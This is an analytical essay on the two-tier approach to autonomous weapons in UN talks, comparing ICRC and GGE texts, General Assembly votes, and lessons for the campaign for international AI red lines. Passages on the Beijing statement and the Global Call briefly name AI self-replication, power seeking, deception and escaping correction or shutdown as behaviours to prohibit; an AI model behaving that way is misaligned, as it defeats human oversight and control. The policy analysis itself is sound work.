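# The two-tier approach to autonomous weapons and its lessons for international AI red lines

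## Autonomous weapons talks and the campaign for AI red lines

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone activates it. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Since 2021, many of them and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) have favoured a "two-tier" treaty, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The talks are continuing but have not yet produced a treaty.

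A younger campaign wants governments to agree on red lines for artificial intelligence more generally, meaning uses or behaviours they would never permit. Candidates include AI systems that copy themselves to other computers without authorisation, AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, and AI that people can no longer correct or shut down. The scientists and non-profit organisations leading the campaign want an agreement by the end of 2026. Much like the diplomats who have worked on autonomous weapons for over a decade, they are seeking an international ban on parts of a technology that powerful states are eager to develop.

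### What an autonomous weapon is

The definition above follows the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the organisation whose mandate includes promoting the laws of war. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, movement and radar signals. The weapon strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the outline and infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user has chosen the type of target in advance but not the specific target, and probably will not know exactly when or where the strike will happen.

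A weapon can meet this definition without using AI. Landmines do, since the victim's presence sets them off, and the ICRC treats them as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Much military AI falls outside the definition, including drones that steer themselves towards a target a person has already picked and software, however advanced, that recommends targets to a commander.

The Phalanx gun on American warships is one example that falls inside it. According to the U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx first went to sea in 1980 on the USS Coral Sea. The radar-guided 20-millimetre gun fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft that have got past a fleet's other defences. It can search for, evaluate and track a threat, open fire and check whether it has destroyed the target, all without a person's help. Crews supervise guns of this type and can call off an attack.

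Most autonomous weapons in service operate under similar limits. By the ICRC's account, armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and an operator is almost always watching and able to step in. The worry is that these limits are loosening. Armed forces are bringing AI into targeting, developing swarms, and buying more "loitering" munitions, which circle an area until they find something to hit.

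### The three duties

The debate centers on three duties under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these duties. The ICRC also considers them customary law, which binds even states that never joined the Protocol.

Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, which is to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Soldiers who are surrendering, wounded or unconscious are also protected. Whether a target is lawful often depends on context. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a civilian truck becomes one only while soldiers are using it, and that can change after someone activates a weapon but before it fires. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to strike utility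 trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians could easily trigger it. People are even harder to classify. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it.

The proportionality rule in Articles 51 and 57 forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". So an attack that kills civilians is not automatically unlawful. Someone has to weigh the harm against the advantage beforehand, and both depend on where and when the strike happens. Destroying a radar beside a hospital would probably harm more civilians than destroying the same radar in an empty desert, and the military value of destroying it may fall as the battle moves on.

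Article 57 requires anyone who plans or carries out an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances allow, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. The duty to cancel is hard to fulfil when a machine acts too fast for anyone to stop it. The ICRC argues that the law may require attackers to use a different weapon if it would leave time to intervene and using it is feasible.

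All three duties require a judgement about a specific attack, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to make that judgement before knowing the attack's details. The ICRC therefore treats the attack as beginning when the weapon is activated, so the commander must be satisfied at that moment about every strike the weapon might carry out across its whole area and period of operation. This is manageable for Phalanx in the open sea, because little besides a missile approaches a warship at a missile's speed. It is close to impossible in a crowded city, which is why the ICRC wants binding limits on targets, places and durations. Its reading is not settled law, and the ICRC acknowledges that opinions differ on when an attack begins and that states disagree about what the existing rules require.

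### The convention and its consensus rule

States took the issue of autonomous weapons to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The treaty had 128 member states in March 2025, according to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025) from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The convention itself contains only general provisions, and the prohibitions are in attached protocols, as UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* explains. There are five protocols so far, on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members can add a protocol when a new weapon appears, which made the CCW a natural place to discuss autonomous weapons. But every member has to agree to the addition, as the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional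 Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* points out.

The members also decide nearly everything else by consensus, so any participating state can block a treaty text, a mandate for further talks or the rules for a single meeting by formally objecting. Governments knew this when they chose the venue. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and according to the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, it clearly mattered to governments that one country could block a decision in the CCW. Prizeman (2026) notes in a UN paper that disarmament negotiations under UN auspices have traditionally sought consensus whatever their formal rules.

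The main steps up to 2023, most of them from UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems, the term in use at the CCW), were these:

- 2013: Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator on extrajudicial executions, reports on the subject, and the CCW's members agree to hold an informal meeting of experts.
- 2014: The experts meet for four days in May, with a French ambassador in the chair. Two more informal meetings follow, in 2015 and 2016.
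- 2016: The Fifth Review Conference creates the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a body with a formal mandate and open to all members. Review conferences take place every five years.
- 2017: The GGE meets for the first time, for five days.
- 2019: The CCW's members adopt eleven guiding principles that the GGE has drawn up over two years.
- 2021: The GGE meets for twenty days and adopts no substantive report. In December the Sixth Review Conference gives it a new task, to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".
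- 2023: The GGE converges on the view that states must not use an autonomous weapon that is incapable of complying with IHL.

The last of these steps changed less than it appears to, because the Sixth Review Conference had affirmed almost the same thing two years earlier and a weapon that nobody can use lawfully was already unlawful.

The GGE had a more ambitious mandate for 2024 to 2026. Its members were to work out the elements of an "instrument", meaning an agreed text, "without prejudging its nature", which let states that wanted a binding treaty and states that wanted something weaker work on the same draft. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group and kept a "rolling text", which he revised after each round. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens by describing the weapons, much as the ICRC does, as a combination of weapons and technology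 that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Even this description is provisional, because the group worked on the understanding that nothing had reached consensus until everything had. The mandate closed with the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, where the members extended the discussions for two more years, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

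Disputes over procedure took up much of the talks' time. According to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, Russia contested the opening of the GGE's March 2022 session and then blocked basic procedural decisions for two days. Discussion began only after the chair declared the meeting informal, which ended the recording and live-streaming. The CCW's annual meeting in November 2024 also went ahead informally. Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the others accepted restrictions on observers, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024). Both organisations want a treaty and were among those at risk of exclusion, so their accounts are not neutral, but the official report of the GGE on LAWS (2022) confirms that the group met "in an informal format" from 9 to 11 March. The United Nations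 (2018) had credited the CCW's openness to civil society, which Russia sought to restrict in 2024, with helping to bring about the GGE.

### The Beijing statement

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the OECD's AI website, defines an AI red line as a specific and non-negotiable prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that is too dangerous, high-risk or unethical to permit. A ban on a use forbids people from using AI for a purpose such as mass surveillance of the public, even if the system is capable of it, while a ban on a behaviour requires that the system itself be unable to engage in that behaviour, even when a user tells it to. The explainer lists autonomous weapons among the uses. Self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and runs there without human authorisation, is a behaviour.

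The best-known early list came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023. The second took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Its hosts were the Safe AI Forum, a project of the American research non-profit FAR.AI, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories to the closing statement. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. British government officials and senior people from two Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and ByteDance, also signed.

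The IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five red lines, on autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. The signatories called on states to immediately require developers to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. They wanted national regulators to adopt globally aligned rules against crossing the lines, and countries whose rules failed an international audit to lose access to global markets. They also wanted multilateral institutions with enforcement powers. Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems will not cross a line, and both developers and public funders were asked to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

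On the second day the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" but did not have to commit to anything, according to the organisers' own *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). As AI Safety in China noted at the time, the statement has no binding requirements, and the two companies whose people signed it did not commit themselves to any particular safety measure. The meeting did show that prominent experts from rival countries could agree on a list of red lines. The dialogues have continued, most recently in London in 2026, where the participants concentrated on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

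### The Global Call

Eighteen months after Beijing, on 22 September 2025, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society (a non-profit that advises governments) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley organised the call. The launch release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists more than 200 people and 70 organisations as signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported that scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed.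 The list has since grown to more than 300 people and 90 organisations, but it includes no governments.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines demands that governments reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Unlike the Beijing group, its organisers endorse no particular lines. They give examples, covering both uses and behaviours, and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This surely made the text easier to sign, but it also postponed the part of the work on which the GGE had reached only provisional wording after nine years.

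The campaign's timetable also falls short of its headline demand for a finished, enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, because negotiations would only be starting by then. In the plan the organisers sketched, states would endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and take up a fuller set at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them.

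The organisers want a later treaty to have a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it. They suggest modelling the verifiers on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

### What might carry over

Campaigners for AI red lines already draw on disarmament. One of their example red lines would forbid weapons that kill people without meaningful human control, and they cite the 1997 landmine ban as proof that smaller states and civil society can make binding law without the largest military powers. Some parts of the two-tier strategy may suit AI red lines better than others, so each should be considered separately: the test for a ban, the regulated tier, the legal basis, the exemptions, the forum, and the timing and deadline. For example, an autonomous weapons treaty can build on the duties of distinction,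 proportionality and precautions, which were in force long before anyone proposed such a treaty. It is much less clear which existing law could provide the basis for a red line on AI models that copy themselves.

People who follow the talks disagree about why the strategy has been slow to gain acceptance. Human Rights Watch (2022) blamed the forum, saying that the CCW's members lack a common purpose, need consensus, and set no deadlines, and that some of them try to keep others out of the room. On this account, a majority always wanted a binding treaty but the procedure prevented it, so the red-lines campaign could avoid the same outcome by going elsewhere. The other explanation is that some states see strict limits as against their interests. ABC News reported from Geneva in November 2026 that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop these weapons, and activists accused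 both of blocking stronger language. If that is the real obstacle, a friendlier forum would produce a treaty without the states whose restraint matters most. The two explanations overlap, since a veto is useful only to a state with interests to protect. They can be distinguished where no state has a veto, above all in the General Assembly, where governments have to vote publicly and a single objection can't block a decision.

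## How the two-tier approach sorts weapons

The ICRC proposed the two-tier approach in May 2021 as a middle course between the total ban on autonomous weapons that some campaigners wanted and the compliance with existing laws of war that the US government was pressing for. Paul Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, told Defense One (2021) that the ICRC had drawn on both positions. According to *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, a summary by the British weapons-law non-profit Article 36, the proposal would have states prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and regulate the design and use of the rest.

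Scharre predicted that if states took up the idea, they would argue about what terms like "unpredictable" mean. They did, and according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, they are still debating which weapons to prohibit and which to restrict.

Governments have also written their own versions. France and Germany made proposals in 2021 and 2022, China submitted a paper on unacceptable weapons in 2022, a US-led group tabled draft articles in 2023, and states that want a treaty drafted a protocol. The GGE's first rolling text is the closest to a common version. Robert in den Bosch compiled it in 2024 from the proposals and positions that states had brought to the group, as he recalled at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

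UNODA lists versions of the text from December 2025 and June 2026, a draft final report from July and a revised draft from 3 September. The group adopted the final report on the night of 4 September. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) said that all 128 members of the convention had agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use.

In every version of the two-tier approach, a government sorts a weapon in three steps. It first decides whether the weapon is autonomous in the relevant sense. If so, it checks the weapon against the prohibitions. If none applies, the government must limit how, where and against what its forces use the weapon.

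### Which weapons count

The definition in the December 2025 rolling text by the GGE on LAWS covers a weapon even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, or if the weapon only destroys equipment without killing anyone. Without the first clarification, the definition might have excluded nearly every autonomous weapon in service, because somebody has set their target parameters. The second matters because the group's official subject is "lethal" weapons, so a government might otherwise have argued that a gun for shooting down missiles was outside the group's scope.

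According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stated for the record hours before the adoption that the group understood the definition to depend on what a weapon can do, regardless of its intended purpose or main function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but did not adopt them. A gun that sailors normally fire themselves therefore meets the definition if it also has a fully automatic mode.

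He also explained how specific a person's choice of target has to be. Planners may pick out a "specific group of targets", such as an enemy formation they have identified, or they may give the weapon only a category and leave it to determine which objects in that category to attack. A weapon that works from a category stays within the definition. By implication, a missile falls outside the definition if an officer sends it against three tanks she has located, but inside it if she sends it to look for tanks, even if its software is identical in both cases.

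States may not firmly agree on this definition. The legal blog EJIL: Talk! subtitled its 2026 analysis, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, "Consensus Without Agreement?". Türkiye said for the record that it regards the definition as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. The December text also mentioned the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" at a later stage. A government could join the consensus and still argue, once real negotiations began, that its own missile defences should be exempt.

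### What each version bans

The December rolling text contains three prohibitions on use that work differently. One applies to weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or are "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL". Armed forces may not use such weapons anywhere. But it is very hard to prohibit a weapon under this test, because a single realistic lawful use is enough to show that it can comply.

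Another prohibition bars forces from using autonomous weapons if they cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects as IHL requires "in the circumstances of their use". This rule could allow a weapon at sea but prohibit the same weapon in a town, so it sorts uses more than weapons. The remaining prohibition covers attacks on civilians and civilian objects, which are equally unlawful with any other weapon.

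The ICRC (2026) goes further and would prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. A targeting system built on a neural network that performs well in trials but makes choices its engineers can't explain might fail the ICRC's test and pass the GGE's, which covers only the effects.

The GGE treated understanding as a way to reduce risk, not as a condition for allowing a weapon. The December text asked states to use testing, realistic simulation and training to ensure that commanders and operators understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. In den Bosch softened a passage on this in the last week. He reasoned that actual understanding is difficult to ensure, so states should ensure only that it is possible, according to the United Nations' transcript of the 3 September meeting, *Group of Governmental Experts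 on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

The ICRC's other ban, on weapons "designed or used to target humans directly", has no counterpart in the rolling text. The word "directly" matters because tanks, ships and aircraft usually have people inside. The ban would cover a weapon that recognises a human body but not one that recognises the outline of a tank, even though striking the tank will probably kill its crew. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) recommended adding this ban to any future treaty. Bonnie Docherty asked for the same thing in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group, but said the change could wait for negotiations.

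China's 2022 paper instead listed criteria for a ban, including that the weapon's operation cannot be terminated. The ban's scope depends on whether a weapon must meet all the criteria or only one. If it must meet all of them, any weapon with an off switch is acceptable, however badly it distinguishes soldiers from civilians, and the ban could cover almost nothing. If meeting one is enough, the ban is much broader.

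A prohibition on using a weapon also leaves open whether states may build it. Under the December text, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with IHL. They could keep the minimum number necessary for training and developing countermeasures, and would have to destroy those once they no longer needed them.

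In September the chair removed a paragraph that appears to be the successor to this one. According to the 3 September transcript, he said that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria regretted the deletion because the paragraph had covered manufacturing, and Armenia would have liked the revised draft to address transfers. The remaining text mostly banned using the weapons. Such a ban is hard to rely on in a war, when a government that has already built and stored a weapon has the strongest reasons to use it.

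### Limits on the weapons that pass

Most autonomous weapons would fall outside both sets of prohibitions, so the rules for the regulated tier would affect far more of what armed forces do. The table compares the ICRC's proposed limits with those in the December 2025 rolling text.

| Subject | ICRC | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the limits | Binding | Mostly measures that states "should" take |
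| Types of target | Only objects that are military by nature | Limits on target types, and use only against "military objects" |
| Duration, area and scale | Limits on all three | Limits on all three, and on the number of engagements |
| Civilians nearby | Use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | A defined perimeter, to minimise the likelihood of harm to civilians |
| Human role | Effective supervision and timely intervention | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" under a responsible chain of command |
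| Ending an attack | Deactivation or, where necessary, self-destruction or self-neutralisation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or self-neutralisation |

The lists look alike, and the ICRC endorsed the chair's draft as a strong basis for a treaty. The lists differ most over civilians. The ICRC would keep autonomous weapons away from them altogether, while the GGE would let a commander use one near them after judging the attack lawful.

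The ICRC's limit on targets also differs from the rolling text's more than the similar wording suggests. An object that is military by nature, such as a tank or a warship, remains a lawful target nearly all the time. The ICRC's rule would permit attacks only on objects of this kind, so it would exclude a civilian truck that soldiers have taken over. The rolling text does not define "military objects", so the phrase could be read as including or excluding such a truck.

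Under the GGE's measure on machine learning, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters, for example by learning during an attack, without human intervention. This also supports the other limits, since restricting a weapon to one type of target has little effect if the weapon can change the type. Türkiye said it understood the corresponding paragraph of the final report to allow weapons to act autonomously within parameters that a person has authorised, including for navigation and self-protection.

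The phrase about human control changed during the last round. In her statement on 1 September, Docherty strongly recommended linking the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". By the end of the session, Türkiye was referring to the text's provisions on "control and human judgment", and In den Bosch used much the same phrase when he presented the report the following week. That word order seems to allow control by something other than a person. States also dispute the provision's content. Russia holds that each state should decide on the forms and methods of control. Türkiye holds that the phrase adds no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control.

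Some of the GGE's measures apply long before any attack. Under the December text, states should conduct a legal review of each autonomous weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. They should review it again after any modification that significantly affects how it selects targets or its likely effects. They should also take steps against bias in data sets and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The measures on accountability include understandable interfaces, operator training and internal procedures for investigating possible violations.

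### Three weapons under two sets of rules

Suppose a government applies the ICRC's rules, and then the December 2025 rolling text, to three weapons: the Phalanx gun that defends ships against missiles, a loitering munition that searches for radars, and a drone that attacks people whose shape, heat and movement match a stored profile of an enemy fighter.

Phalanx counts as autonomous under both versions because it can complete an attack without its crew, even though they are watching it. Neither version bans it, because people can predict what it will shoot at. On the open sea, it also meets the limits, because missiles are military by nature, the engagement is short, civilians are usually absent, and the crew can switch the gun off.

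The ICRC's limit and the rolling text lead to different results when the ship enters a busy harbour. Read strictly, the ICRC's limit would require the crew to turn off the automatic mode, because civilians are all around. Under the rolling text, the captain could leave it on if she could anticipate the effects, including where stray rounds would land, and judged the expected civilian harm proportionate to protecting the ship. Many naval officers would surely find the ICRC's answer hard to accept, since a missile can also reach the ship in a harbour and might kill civilians as well as sailors.

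Whether the radar-hunting munition meets the GGE's definition depends on how officers use it. It probably doesn't if they have located a particular group of radars and sent it to destroy them, but it does if they send it to search an area for any radar of a certain type.

In the latter case, both versions would first require the officers to know how reliably the weapon recognises its targets. If it confused air-defence radars with those at civilian airports, the ICRC's version might ban it as unpredictable. The rolling text would forbid using it wherever both kinds of radar were within range, but not necessarily over a stretch of sea.

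Now suppose the munition recognises the right radars nearly every time, and the enemy has parked one in a town. The ICRC's limits would rule out sending the munition to search there, though the attacker could still strike the radar with a weapon whose target a person had chosen. The rolling text would leave the decision to the commander, who would have to weigh the expected harm to the townspeople against the value of destroying the radar. She should also limit how long and over what area the munition searches, and how many attacks it can carry out.

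The ICRC position and the rolling text differ most on the drone that selects people. The ICRC would ban it everywhere, even with better sensors or on a battlefield with no civilians. The rolling text contains no such rule, so the government would have to ask whether the drone could ever be used lawfully.

The drone's manufacturer could describe using it in a closed military zone that no civilian enters. A critic could answer that soldiers surrender and fall wounded in closed zones too, and that the drone will attack them if it fails to detect this. The verdict would then depend on how well the drone recognises surrender and injury, and the government that wants the drone would judge that. If the drone passed, the government would still have to show before each use that it could anticipate and limit the drone's effects.

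The rolling text might change this result, because it says that states should restrict the use of autonomous weapons to "military objects", and a person is not an object. But the measure is only a "should", and its stated aim is to protect civilians. The ICRC evidently didn't think the GGE's wording settled the matter, because it was still asking for an explicit ban on targeting people in August 2026. An off switch would meet the rolling text's measure on deactivation, and would also mean that the drone didn't meet China's criterion on impossibility of termination.

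### Does a narrow ban add anything?

A ban limited to weapons that can never comply with IHL covers only weapons that IHL already forbids, so states that want no new restrictions can accept it while giving up little. Russia welcomed the GGE's report at the September preparatory meeting and in the same speech said it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions, since IHL already applied in full. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new obligations.

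Such a ban would not be entirely redundant for every state, however. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty behind several of the duties in question. It stated that "must" in the report applies to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations, and it declined to acknowledge that the report's formulations reflect settled customary law. These reservations suggest that restating the rules could have legal effect. A binding text without such reservations could impose new obligations on states outside the Protocol, even if it only repeated what the Protocol's members already accept.

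Supporters of a written ban have three replies to the redundancy objection, and the most general is that a ban would make the law clearer. Austria argued at the preparatory meeting that without legal clarity there would be a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which could undermine the law itself. This is a fair point about autonomous weapons, since governments can agree that indiscriminate attacks are illegal while disagreeing about whether a munition may search a valley for six hours. But a ban on weapons "incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" would not help them, because they disagree about what complies. A test of whether a commander can anticipate and limit the effects is more useful, but most of the clarity would come from the regulated tier's limits on time, area and targets.

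A written ban could also help the lawyers who review new weapons. A common text would give a lawyer assessing the radar-hunting munition a list of questions for the engineers: how often it mistakes one radar for another, how far it can fly, how many attacks it can make, whether it can change its own target settings, and how an operator can stop it. It would also give her grounds to demand a new review after a software update. But each state reviews its own weapons, and nothing in the December text's provisions on reviews lets outsiders check a result. States would exchange their review practices only voluntarily, taking into account national security and commercial secrecy.

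The third reply is that a public prohibition can stigmatise a weapon, so that even governments that have not accepted the rule hesitate to use it. This requires people to be able to recognise the weapon. The argument works well for the ICRC's ban on targeting people, because "a machine that hunts people" is easy to picture and condemn. It works poorly for the ban that the GGE could agree on, since "a weapon incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" could be almost anything and no government will admit to owning one.

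Restating a rule also risks weakening it, as the deleted paragraph on manufacturing illustrates. The chair could not find a verb that would both satisfy those who objected to treaty language and keep existing duties at full strength, so he left the matter out. Switzerland had the same worry about the whole text, and said it would check whether the text preserved existing obligations without "weakening, qualifying, or interpreting them". This precaution is sensible, but it limits how much a restatement can clarify, since clarifying a rule generally means interpreting it.

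A wider ban would avoid the redundancy problem by adding new law. But every addition gives some state a reason to refuse, and under the consensus rule one refusal blocks the text. Even the narrower text barely survived. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing.

Most supporters of stricter rules chose to accept the agreement and try to extend it later. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the final report as falling short of the group's progress but as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. This strategy makes sense if negotiations follow and negotiators seriously consider the stricter proposals. Otherwise, supporters will have given up a ban on weapons that target people in exchange for a rule against weapons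 that were already illegal.

The regulated tier can partly solve this problem, because strict limits can add new law without banning any more weapons. A binding rule that kept autonomous weapons away from civilians would change how armed forces use Phalanx and the radar-hunting munition, while letting them keep both. States that value their freedom to use these weapons would object to that rule too.

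## State support for the two tiers and the causes of delay

Every year since 2023, more than 150 governments have voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and in 2025 a somewhat smaller majority accepted a paragraph that mentions the two-tier approach. Support for a binding treaty is harder to measure, because a government can vote for more talks, or agree that states should ban some of these weapons and regulate the others, and still refuse to sign one.

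### Votes in the General Assembly

The Assembly votes on each resolution twice. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually follows in December. The table gives the votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | States against in the First Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
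| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Human Rights Watch (2024) welcomed the 166 votes of December 2024 as a record, but most of the increase from 152 the year before was probably due to attendance. By Stop Killer Robots' count, the 2023 resolution had won 164 votes in committee, seven weeks before it got 152 in the full Assembly. In 2024 the total rose between the two stages, from the 161 committee votes reported in Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The group's *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the five extra votes to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, none of which is likely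 to build autonomous weapons. Its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports about the same level of support for the 2026 resolution, so support has hardly changed in four years.

The opponents have changed more. Russia and Belarus have voted no every time. North Korea abstained in 2023 and has voted no since. Between 2023 and 2025, Israel moved from abstaining to voting no, and India moved from voting no to voting yes. The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and no in 2025. Six states opposed the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) in the final vote, more than in any earlier final vote.

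The American reversal matters most, but it probably had little to do with the two tiers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US also opposed other texts on military AI that autumn. Six days before the committee voted on autonomous weapons, the US cast the only vote against a resolution on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which 172 states supported, according to UN roll calls. The US seems to have turned against UN disarmament texts in general. Its earlier yes votes did not mean that it wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, since it was already arguing in 2021 for compliance with existing law.

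A yes vote commits a government to very little. Computer Weekly explains that most UN resolutions express an opinion and only the Security Council's are binding. Campaigners acknowledged that the 2023 resolution did not call for negotiations. Governments also voted yes for different reasons. Egypt's representative said his country supported the 2023 resolution because an algorithm must never fully control a decision to kill, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). A government with that ethical objection might prefer a much wider ban than the two-tier approach offers.

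### Support for the two tiers and for negotiations

The 2025 committee vote allows a finer measurement, because delegations also voted on individual paragraphs. One paragraph in the preamble noted the call for a two-tier approach. It passed by 135 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. An operative paragraph on future negotiations passed by 135 votes to 5, with 13 abstentions. The United Nations published the votes by country, and they fall into a few patterns:

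| States | Whole resolution | Two-tier paragraph | Negotiations paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, Russia, United States | Against | Against | Against |
| Belarus | Against | Abstained | Against |
| North Korea | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| Argentina | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| China, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Paraguay, Romania, South Korea | For | Abstained | Abstained |
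| India, Nepal | For | For | Abstained |
| France, Germany, United Kingdom and most others | For | For | For |

The drop from 156 votes for the resolution to 135 for the two-tier paragraph makes the disagreement look larger than it was. Of the 156 governments that supported the resolution, 134 also voted for the paragraph, six abstained on it, and 16, including Kenya and Rwanda, have no recorded vote on it. The 135th vote came from Nicaragua, which abstained on the resolution as a whole. So nearly all the resolution's supporters that voted on the paragraph accepted a mention of the two tiers.

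Noting a call is still weaker support than joining it, and a state that joins may still not want a treaty. India voted for the two-tier paragraph but abstained on negotiations. France, Germany and the United Kingdom voted for both, but a year later in Geneva they resisted binding rules, according to BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a digest of Guardian reporting. Their votes in New York did not bind them, whereas in Geneva they were deciding the mandate for the next talks.

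### Reports, joint statements and press counts

Governments have also set out their positions in writing. The 2023 resolution asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect the views of states and others and to report the following year on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical questions. The Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that many respondents complained that the GGE had made no notable progress after years of discussion. Submissions are more useful than votes for learning why a government holds its view, but less useful for counting how many governments share it, because only governments that care about the subject are likely to write, and each chooses which questions to answer.

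Joint statements come closer to a commitment, since a government has to sign a specific text. Seventy states joined one in the First Committee in 2022, and Stop Killer Robots describes the first resolution as building on it. In 2025 a cross-regional group of states went further and declared the rolling text ready to serve as the basis for negotiations. In *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots urged them to begin with all willing states. Signing the 2025 statement is good evidence that a government would join negotiations, but not signing is poor evidence that it would stay out, because governments often prefer to speak alone or wait for their allies.

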